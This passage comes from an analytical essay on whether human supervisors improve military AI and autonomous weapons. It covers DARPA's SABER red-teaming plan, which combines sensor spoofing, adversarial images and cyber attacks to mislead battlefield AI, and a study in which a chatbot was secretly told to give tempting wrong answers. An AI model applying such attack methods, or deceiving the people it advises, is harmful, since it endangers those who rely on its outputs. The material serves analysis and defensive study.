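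Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is encouraging because nobody had to read a log before the software acted. Axios does not report what the investigators found. If it was a false alarm, the soldiers lost a tool needlessly, and an enemy who could trigger such alarms could disable useful applications without controlling them.

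Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside its other tests over the past year, but the article gives no results. It describes soldiers at Fort Irwin who kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard can't show a hundred moving drones, and soldiers can't use it to check the tablet if they copied the map from there. But an intruder in NGC2 can't change information that comes by voice from another unit.

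Security can also get in the way of fighting. An earlier version of the tablet software required troops to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves or riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once. A single login is probably necessary in battle, but it makes an unattended or captured tablet more dangerous unless other safeguards work.

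### SABER and attacks on the AI itself

Most of these tests concerned ordinary software weaknesses. In 2025 DARPA began recruiting for its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, to find out how an enemy could attack the AI in a weapon under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

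DARPA's statement deserves considerable weight because an agency that wants money to study a threat would have had good reason to cite a battlefield demonstration if it knew of one it could discuss. The statement is a reason not to treat the laboratory results with stickers and umbrellas as proof that armies can disable each other's drones this way. It does not show that the weapons are safe, because DARPA also found that nobody had a well-developed way to test them.

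Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that builds and delivers the model. SABER's red team will combine physical tricks, adversarial examples, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. For example, the team could use a cyber attack to access a camera's data and alter it to mislead the recognition software.

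*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. The first target is a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. It may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a vegetation sensor. The red team will try to reduce the vehicle's average speed.

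The second target is a small helicopter-type drone that must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission using an ordinary camera and possibly a thermal one. In Bastian's plan, electronic warfare cuts off the human controller, and the red team then feeds false information to the software that has taken over. The Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170's capture describes the same combination.

DARPA will score the red team's effectiveness, R, as

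R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, with T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights. The combined score, R, is then 2.5. Halving the time and cost would raise R to about 3.5, a gain of 41 per cent. DARPA's goal for the last experiment in each exercise is a 40 per cent gain over the first, so the team could meet it without slowing the vehicle any further. P would be more useful than R for judging the risk to a weapon.

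SABER's red team must handle several sensors at once and will work with different levels of knowledge about its target, from full access to almost none. Comparing results across those levels could show how much of the laboratory attackers' success came from seeing inside the model. DARPA will also judge how the attacks affect decisions by a human on the loop, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which excludes cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes. SABER may therefore show how to mislead one vehicle's AI, but it is not designed to show what a false track would do to a whole network.

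DARPA planned to start the programme in early November 2025. Including four months of preparation, the ground-vehicle exercise would last until around the start of December 2026, and the drone exercise would follow. The programme page gives no results. Participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication, so a lack of public results would not mean that the attacks had failed.

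### Fewer people to check the tests

DARPA expects DOT&E, among other organisations, to take over SABER's methods, but the office now has fewer people to use them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions not required by law. Its civilian workforce fell from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the office's redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

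GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts left the office less able to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to handle, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. These staff had an interest in defending their office, and GAO does not identify a weapon that reached troops with such a fault because of the cuts. But the figures support their complaint about workload. Although the office's list of programmes fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

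Some of the lost posts were later restored. GAO's breakdown shows 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026. The programme that assesses cyber defences went from ten posts to five, then up to nine. Some weapons also left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged their programmes, so the shorter list does not mean that 92 weapons went without scrutiny.

Fast-track projects are a larger gap. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on one fast-track route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services can still test the others themselves, but without the same independent review. Outsiders may also find the results harder to follow. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that the Pentagon removed the website links to the office's annual reports and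 oversight lists, citing operational security, although the files stayed online.

### What intrusion means for the choice between machines and teams

An intruder who changes a shared track misleads both an autonomous weapon and a human-machine team. As with spoofing, the team has an advantage only if someone has a separate source, such as a direct view of the sky or a voice report from a radar crew, and has time to use it. GAO's cases give little reason to expect an operator to detect an intrusion from the screen alone, but removing the operator still removes one chance of catching it.

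Software can also do some of this checking, and faster than a person. It can compare radars, verify that a message came from an authorised sender and isolate an application that behaves oddly. An autonomous system can have these protections too, so NGC2's quarantine is not an argument for either side.

Human operators also give an intruder more ways in, because they need accounts, passwords, terminals and communication links. On the early NGC2, a single stolen account could have exposed everything. Russia's later V2U drones had no modem that an enemy could hack during flight, but someone could still have tampered with their software or target data before launch, and nobody could then have called them back.

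A link that carries only an abort order would be a compromise. Engineers could protect it more easily than a link that carries video and targeting data, because the weapon would accept only one kind of message. An enemy who imitated that message could call off a whole attack, but could not use it to choose a new target.

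## Whether people notice when the machine is deceived

An abort link is useful only if someone realises there is a reason to abort. The case for human-machine teams depends heavily on this, because a supervisor who never notices a deception adds only delay. The supervisor needs a separate source of information, the skill to interpret it, the time to use it and the authority to overrule the machine.

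The check fails if any of these four is missing. If each were present in 80 per cent of attacks, independently of the others, all four would be present in 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

Armed forces sometimes have good reason to withhold the authority to override a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because a manual correction makes a crash more likely. That rule makes sense when the flight computer has accurate data, but it would be dangerous if an enemy could falsify them. Kahn, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

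### Comparing a drone's camera with its map

In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) used a simulator to test whether operators can detect false satellite signals by comparing the camera picture with the map. Thirty-six people supervised drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They also had to keep the drones away from hazards and count road junctions in the pictures.

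When a simulated attack began, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course, and the operator received a warning 10 to 20 seconds later. Seven of the 15 warnings were false alarms. The operator looked for a landmark, such as an oddly shaped junction, and decided whether the camera view matched the map.

Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. Overall, they were right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for someone who treated every warning as real. This is a good result for people who had only a tutorial and a practice session, and supervising six drones instead of three did not make them significantly worse. Frequent video-game players did better. Participants who took longer to decide were right less often, but hurrying would not necessarily help, since people also take longer when they are unsure.

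The experiment measured how well people check a warning, and gives little evidence of whether they would notice an attack without one. A 30-degree turn is also far larger than the smallest change of direction people can see, about 2 degrees. A careful attacker would make the drone drift slowly. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out that some false-data attacks can go undetected even by systems that compare several sensors.

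Real attacks will probably make up a smaller share of warnings in practice than in the simulator. If one warning in 20 were real, and operators judged as well as they did in the simulator, about four in five of the drones they took over would be flying normally.

Operators could check at regular or unpredictable moments instead of waiting for a warning. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019) models an advisory program that decides when to prompt the operator for a location check, and calculates the drone's chances of reaching its target with a limited number of checks. Such a program makes better use of the operator's attention, but the operator then depends on it to know when to check.

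Software can also compare a drone's video with its reported positions, and Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici (2022), in *VISAS*, propose a method that does this to detect spoofing in real time. An autonomous drone could carry such software, so the simulator results do not by themselves justify keeping a person to monitor it.

### When the machine gives bad advice

Even people with independent information may trust the machine more than they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output despite good reason to accept it.

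*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers said came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the algorithm. After adjustment for other differences, the probability of changing was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was often right. Participants had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft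 correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the algorithm's.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

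These percentages leave out the mistakes that people and the AI shared. If a participant had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI agreed, there was no answer to change, and the number of trials implies that the researchers counted this as rejecting bad advice. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the test, their final answer would have been wrong about 31 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. In 23 per cent of cases they would have made the same mistake themselves, and in 8 per cent they would have given up a correct answer. The same calculation gives about 66 per cent for the public. These larger figures matter more for a weapon's supervisor, because the weapon would fire the same shot whether the supervisor had already made the AI's mistake or was persuaded by it.

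A similar problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure appears to include trials in which people were already right and had no reason to switch, so it doesn't measure how often participants distrusted the AI.

### The 30-second limit

People often claim that a 30-second time limit roughly triples the odds of following faulty AI. The figure comes from a January 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, uses it to argue that people who approve military targets under pressure may simply accept the machine's choice.

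Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In most conditions, they could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The false advice was closer to deliberate deception than random errors would be, because it matched a mistake people already tend to make.

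In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI answered 46 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to AI got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and 32 per cent when its answer was wrong. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Access to AI also raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, although about half its answers were wrong.

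The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people unlimited time. The time limit hardly changed how often people followed bad advice. When they consulted the AI, people with unlimited time followed its bad advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, and people with 30 seconds did so in 72.3 per cent.

The tripling comes from a combined analysis of all three experiments, which compares the odds that people followed bad advice with the odds that they rejected it and solved the puzzle. The time limit cut the share who did both by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. The share who rejected the advice but still got the answer wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14 per cent. Some of these people may have run out of time, since the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

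The estimated odds ratio of 3.19 is also very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold difference in the odds. The experiment is fairly good evidence that haste makes it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one, but poor evidence that it makes people more willing to accept a bad one. The distinction matters for weapons because an operator who doubts a target can hold fire without working out what it really is.

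People may find it hardest to supervise machines that are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An enemy could exploit this by holding back a deception until the operators trusted the system. Neither the aircraft test nor the puzzles included an opponent who could learn which errors people missed and then use more of them.

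### The Patriot accidents of 2003

In combat, fear, noise and other tasks make it harder to notice a machine's errors. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The battery received no reply to the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

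According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, although other accounts of the 2003 accidents put one operator's time at under ten seconds. The crew knew that friendly aircraft were flying in the area, but had no information identifying this aircraft as one of them. The communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

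On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By the usual account, the officer with authority over the weapon ordered the launchers to be made ready and did not understand that the system, which was in automatic mode, would fire as soon as they were.

Scharre, writing for CNAS, argues that automation contributed to the operators' poor understanding of the Patriot system in both accidents. The crews had trusted it too much. After the second accident their commanders lost all trust in it, and the US military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion. Nobody had tried to deceive the system in either case, so crews can miss errors even when no enemy has made them look convincing.

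### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of people rejecting a correct machine, and write that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis did not label it an airliner, and members of the crew reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military code.

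The captain had a little under four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. He knew several things that the radar could not show. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran had F-14 fighters at the airport the aircraft had come from, and nobody aboard the aircraft had answered his ship's radio warnings. These facts were true, but they made the mistaken conclusion that the aircraft was hostile seem more likely.

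The display made the crew's mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude repeatedly and compare the numbers. On the frigate USS *Sides*, which was nearby but not fighting the gunboats, the captain followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. A second crew can therefore be a useful check if it is free to form its own opinion and can pass it on in time.

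### HMS *Gloucester*, 1991

Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who was responsible for air defence on the destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, judged correctly with much less time when the ship shot down the Iraqi Silkworm missile heading for USS *Missouri*. About 90 seconds passed between the first radar contact and the missile's destruction.

The contact looked much like the American A-6 aircraft that had been returning along the same route, often with their identification equipment switched off. The search radar did not show height, which would have helped to tell a missile from an aircraft. Riley believed almost at once that he was looking at a missile, but afterwards could not explain how he knew. He thought it had been accelerating, but the radar recordings did not show that.

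The psychologist Gary Klein gives a likely explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998). The missile flew lower than the A-6s, so it emerged from the radar clutter near the coast later and farther out to sea. Riley had watched many aircraft return, and a contact that first appeared in an unusual place could have seemed unusually fast to him. His independent information was his memory of normal traffic. Modern software could store the same pattern and flag a contact that did not fit it, but someone would first have to realise that the place of first contact mattered.

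Riley judged correctly, but these cases cannot show how often officers do so, because Klein was looking for examples of expert intuition and inquiries look into disasters. They do show that extra time alone does not ensure a correct judgement. The captain of *Vincennes* had more than twice as long as Riley, but he had less experience that could help him tell this aircraft from an attacker, and much of what his crew told him was wrong.

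### Pictures that mislead people as well

Patterns designed to fool image-recognition software can also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They altered photographs to fool a group of recognition models, showed each one to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes with these photographs than with versions that had the added pattern turned upside down. The upside-down pattern covered the picture just as much, so hidden detail could not explain the difference.

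In a later experiment, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people pairs of altered pictures with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. Choosing between two pictures that look much the same is very different from mistaking a bus for a tank, so the result does not suggest that such patterns would often deceive an attentive operator.

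The danger is greater when an operator gets only a glimpse of the target. A tenth of a second is much shorter than the five-second reviews in the earlier examples, but a target may be visible only for a moment in shaky video, and an operator with a hundred targets may not look at each for long. Patterns that fool several models at once seem the most likely to affect people too. If so, a manufacturer that uses several models to make deception harder may push an enemy towards patterns that also mislead the operator.

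People can sometimes anticipate a machine's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that software had mislabelled and asked them to guess the software's label. They guessed it more often than chance would predict. An operator might use this ability to work out why a drone has locked on to a patterned umbrella, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

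### What improves people's judgement

Supporters of human-machine teams can reply that better training, displays and sensors would prevent many of these failures. The best measured improvement comes from the third experiment by Shaw and Nave. They paid some of their 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected bad advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

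Even so, they followed bad advice more often than not. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Crews rarely learn at once whether a target they fired on was real, but instructors could tell them during exercises. No participant had to continue without feedback, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last in combat.

The evidence on military training is weaker. The West Point cadets did better than the public, but more of them studied science or engineering, they knew more about AI, and they took the test three years later. To measure the effect of training, an academy would have to choose at random which cadets received it first and test everyone before the rest were trained. Training also doesn't always make people better at catching errors, as shown by the Patriot crews, who were trained to trust their system.

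The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in ordinary use, but if an enemy has found a new deception since the tests, the results would give an operator too much confidence. In the drone simulator, Zhu and colleagues identified two main ways of checking for an attack and found no significant difference in how often they succeeded, so instructors have no clear reason from this study to prefer one.

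Displays could help by making people look for themselves before they accept the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite researchers who favour such designs and warn that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw notes that human experts express doubts, which prompt listeners to question their advice. He and Nave suggest that AI systems could show how certain they are, but did not test this. Showing certainty would probably help with ordinary errors, but it is less promising against an enemy who has designed an input to make the model confident of the wrong answer.

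Separate sensors are the most directly relevant to spoofing, but how much they help operators is hard to measure. Everyone in the drone simulator had the camera, so the researchers could compare the operators' performance only with guessing. A better test would give the camera to half the operators, make the false position drift slowly and issue no warning. It should also test the camera-checking software on its own, because an operator is worth adding only if they catch attacks that the software misses.

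## When a human check is worth its delay

A human check can do more harm than good even when the operator catches deceptions that the software misses, because real attackers may get through during the check. A short calculation can express the gain and the loss in the same units.

### A break-even calculation

A defender's sensors pick up a stream of real attackers and false targets, such as decoys. Software accepts or rejects each object, and in a human-machine team a person then reviews every object the software accepts. The values in this table are invented.

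| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of objects that are false targets | 0.3 |
| m | Chance that the software accepts a false target | 0.6 |
| c | Chance that the person then rejects it | 0.5 |
| F | Cost of engaging a false target | 1 |
| h | Chance that the software accepts a real target | 0.9 |
| v | Chance that the person wrongly rejects it | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that the delay loses a real target the person approved | 0.1 |
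| V | Value of stopping a real target | 1 |

If the system acts alone, false targets cost it s·m·F per object on average. The person rejects a share c of those that reach the screen, which saves s·m·c·F. But the defender now stops a real target only if the person approves it, with probability 1 − v, and the approval comes in time, with probability 1 − d. The check therefore loses a share 1 − (1 − v)(1 − d) of the real targets, which equals v + (1 − v)·d. It pays when

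s·m·c·F > (1 − s)·h·[v + (1 − v)·d]·V.

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.090 and the right side 0.091, so the check makes almost no difference. If a faster attack raises d to 0.4, the right side rises to 0.271 and the system does much better alone. If d stays at 0.1 and the enemy sends enough decoys to raise s to 0.6, the left side is 0.180 and the right side 0.052, so the benefit of the check is more than three times the loss it causes.

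The enemy can influence both numbers. It can send its attackers all at once against a defender who approves every shot, as in the earlier example where 28 of 40 got past a single operator, or send decoys against a defender who checks nothing. A defender who can turn the check on and off is harder to exploit, but has to know when to do so. The check breaks even when about 30 per cent of objects are false if d is 0.1, and about 56 per cent if d is 0.4. To estimate that share, the defender has to tell false targets from real ones, which is what the enemy is trying to prevent.

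The result also depends heavily on c. Experiments on human judgement suggest values from about a third to nearly four-fifths, which would put the left side between 0.06 and 0.14. More time may help the person, but it also lets more attackers through. If a longer look raised c to 0.6 and d to 0.15, the two sides would be 0.108 and 0.121, so the person would make the defence slightly worse despite being more accurate.

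A person also has to do better than a second piece of software. A program that added no delay, caught only 30 per cent of the false targets and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the real ones would gain 0.054 and lose 0.032. On these numbers, it is a better choice than the person who catches half. However, the formula does not count real attackers that the person finds after the software has rejected them. Recovering half of those would add at most 0.035, though the person would then have more objects to review.

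### When the false target is a friend or a civilian

Setting F equal to V probably overstates the loss from shooting at a decoy. If wasting an interceptor is a fifth as bad as letting an attacker through, the check prevents a loss of 0.018 but adds a loss of 0.091. A defender with plenty of cheap interceptors should usually shoot without the check. F is higher when interceptors are scarce, because one fired at a decoy can't be used against the next real attacker.

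Even with d at 0.4, the check is worth making once F is more than about three times V, as it would be for an airliner or a friendly aircraft. In practice, most false targets may be decoys, with a few friends among them. If one in ten is a friend with an F of 20 and the rest are decoys with an F of 1, the average F is 2.9. The check then saves 0.261 and loses 0.271, which is about even again, although the delay loses 40 per cent of the real targets that the person approves. This assumes that the software and the person mistake friends for real targets as often as they mistake decoys for them.

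If friends are rare and there are no decoys, F has to be much larger for the check to be worth its delay. If friends make up 2 per cent of all objects and d is 0.1, hitting a friend must be at least 21 times as bad as missing an attacker. Many people would accept that ratio for an airliner full of passengers and a single cheap drone. They might not accept it if the attacker were a missile that could sink a ship, because V would then be very large too.

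### Who decides what a mistake costs

No sensor can measure F or V. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction (filling in missing information from data) from judgement (deciding what each outcome is worth). Software might predict that an object is a decoy, but people have to decide how bad it would be to shoot at an airliner. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that by making prediction cheaper, machine learning makes judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

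Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They favour human-machine teams for intelligence and planning, where data are also plentiful but the judgement is difficult. They would leave strategy and command to people, because the data are poor and the judgements difficult. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine will then pursue the goal against the wrong target. Deception can create that combination even in a task that seemed safe to automate. For example, an order to shoot down hostile drones stays clear while the enemy corrupts the data used to identify them.

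One objection is that people can set F and V before the fight, as navies in effect do when they put a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automation can work when people specify their judgement in advance. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) reached a similar result in a formal model. In complex situations, the effect of better predictions on the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether those predictions make automated decisions possible. Judgement can therefore become more valuable even if nobody exercises it at the moment of firing.

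The remaining disagreement is about how often a fight will produce a situation that the advance instructions do not fit. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this will happen often, because an enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well will try to change the problem. It may adopt tactics missing from the training data, or present targets that are morally harder to attack. They concede that if an army depends on its people's judgement, the enemy has more reason to attack that judgement with disinformation and by dividing allies. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a peer-reviewed version of their argument, presents a theory about organisations and does not estimate how often an operator would improve a decision to fire.

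### One hundred copies of the same mistake

The break-even formula treats each target separately, so it leaves out the risk that many copies of a weapon fail together. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) advises armed forces to consider how much damage all the copies could do before anyone corrected them.

If a new decoy has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of 100 identical drones, it will fool 20 on average. If the drones' errors are independent, it will fool between 10 and 30 about 99 per cent of the time, and the chance that it fools all 100 is roughly 1 in 10⁷⁰. If the errors have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data, there is a 20 per cent chance that it fools all 100 and an 80 per cent chance that it fools none.

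Whether shared or independent errors are worse depends on how many drones have to work. A defender who needs 60 working drones will almost certainly have them if errors are independent, but has only an 80 per cent chance if errors are shared. A defender who needs 90 is better off with shared errors, because the chance that at least 90 drones work is less than 1 per cent when errors are independent.

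Putting a different model on half the drones would cut the chance of total failure from 20 to 4 per cent if the two models failed independently. They might not, since a pattern that fools one model sometimes fools another.

People also add variety. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Even poor supervisors could therefore protect a large force. If ten operators each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a new trick, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will notice it and can warn the others. For this reason alone, a check may be worth having even if its benefit in a single engagement barely makes up for the delay.

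The assumption of independence is the weak point, because operators who share a display and have all learned to trust the machine, as the Patriot crews had, may all miss the same thing.

Scharre nevertheless thinks the Patriot crews limited the damage in 2003, failing to prevent accidents but stopping them from turning into a long series. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. The day after the first accident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, without killing anyone. Scharre's argument is reasonable, though nobody can know how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have shot down. A rule that halted every battery after a friendly kill might have worked as well, but a person would have had to report the kill because the Patriot could not detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft.

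### Approval, veto, limits and revision

In the most cautious design, a person approves each shot. Scharre's model for this is C-RAM, whose software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire near them. A person then confirms that each target is a rocket or shell. The software keeps track of aircraft better than a person does, and the person is there to handle situations its designers did not foresee. General Murray, however, described C-RAM as firing on a radar detection under rules set beforehand, so practice may have changed or may vary between units.

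With a veto, the weapon fires unless someone stops it. This adds almost no delay, but the person has less chance to catch a mistake. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a veto mode by 2016, according to Scharre. Most of these weapons are on crewed ships, vehicles or bases, where the operator can physically switch them off. A remote supervisor has to rely on software, and an intruder who corrupts the weapon may be able to block the stop command.

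A veto works better when the weapon takes time to arrive. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church but no identifiable radar.

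That check added no delay, because the weapon was already on its way. An interceptor with a 20-second flight could likewise be launched at once, while a person decides whether to call it off. This would do much more to protect friendly forces and civilians than to save ammunition, because an aborted interceptor may be lost anyway.

Limits set beforehand restrict where, when and against what a weapon may fire. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, while the Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both misidentified friendly radars as hostile, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting the wrong targets until it had fired them all.

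The next table gives the net gain per object for three of these designs. It uses the earlier values for s, m, h and V, and an F of 20 for a friend. The other values are again invented. The no-fire zone covers a route that friendly aircraft use.

| Design | Assumptions | False targets are all decoys | One false target in ten is a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, light attack | c = 0.5, v = 0.05, d = 0.1 | −0.001 | 0.170 |
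| Approval, mass attack | c = 0.5, v = 0.05, d = 0.4 | −0.181 | −0.010 |
| Veto | c = 0.2, v = 0.02, d = 0 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| No-fire zone | Excludes 90% of friends, no decoys and 10% of real attackers | −0.063 | 0.261 |

No design is best in every column. The no-fire zone works very well when friends keep to their route, but it does more harm than good against decoys. If an enemy discovers the zone, it can send its attackers through it, and the 10 per cent figure would then be far too low.

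Designers also have to decide what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. In Scharre's terms, a "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also fire in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets. An enemy can jam the link to a fail-deadly weapon, which removes the human supervisor, and then present a decoy. Scharre calls it a strange choice to cut the link on purpose to keep hackers out, because nobody could then recall a weapon that hackers had corrupted before launch.

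People can also revise the system between engagements instead of intervening during them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to need soldiers who can reprogram and repair their AI as conditions change. If engineers halve m from 0.6 to 0.3 before the next raid, they save 0.090 per object, the same as the person who rejected half the false targets, and they add no delay. But someone has to notice the enemy's trick before engineers can retrain the system to counter it.

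A human reviewer can detect deception without delaying every shot. If the reviewer looks at the recordings of one engagement in ten and spots half of the false targets in them, each false engagement has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the deception. After 40 false engagements, the chance that the reviewer has detected it is 87 per cent. This assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent, but a very good decoy might fool the same reviewer every time.

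### Centaurs

Scharre calls the human-machine team a centaur and separates three jobs that the person in it can do. An essential operator makes the weapon work, for instance by steering it. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified. A fail-safe stops the weapon when something goes wrong. The F-15E crew did all three. Scharre expects machines to take over much of the operator's job and do it more accurately, but thinks the other two are much harder to automate.

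His most dramatic example of a fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. F in the break-even formula was enormous, so even a small chance of catching the error justified the wait. The case is weaker evidence for a check by a drone operator who has only a few seconds and lacks comparable knowledge of what the enemy would plausibly do.

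Scharre also used chess teams as evidence in 2016. He noted, though, that people already added nothing when they had only 30 to 60 seconds a move, and he expected that threshold to rise. In the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he conceded that people no longer help in chess at all. He mentioned Kasparov's newer idea of a "shepherd", who chooses a program for a task and lets it work. A shepherd has little to do during an engagement, so the idea supports preset limits and revision more than approval of each shot.

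### Minotaurs

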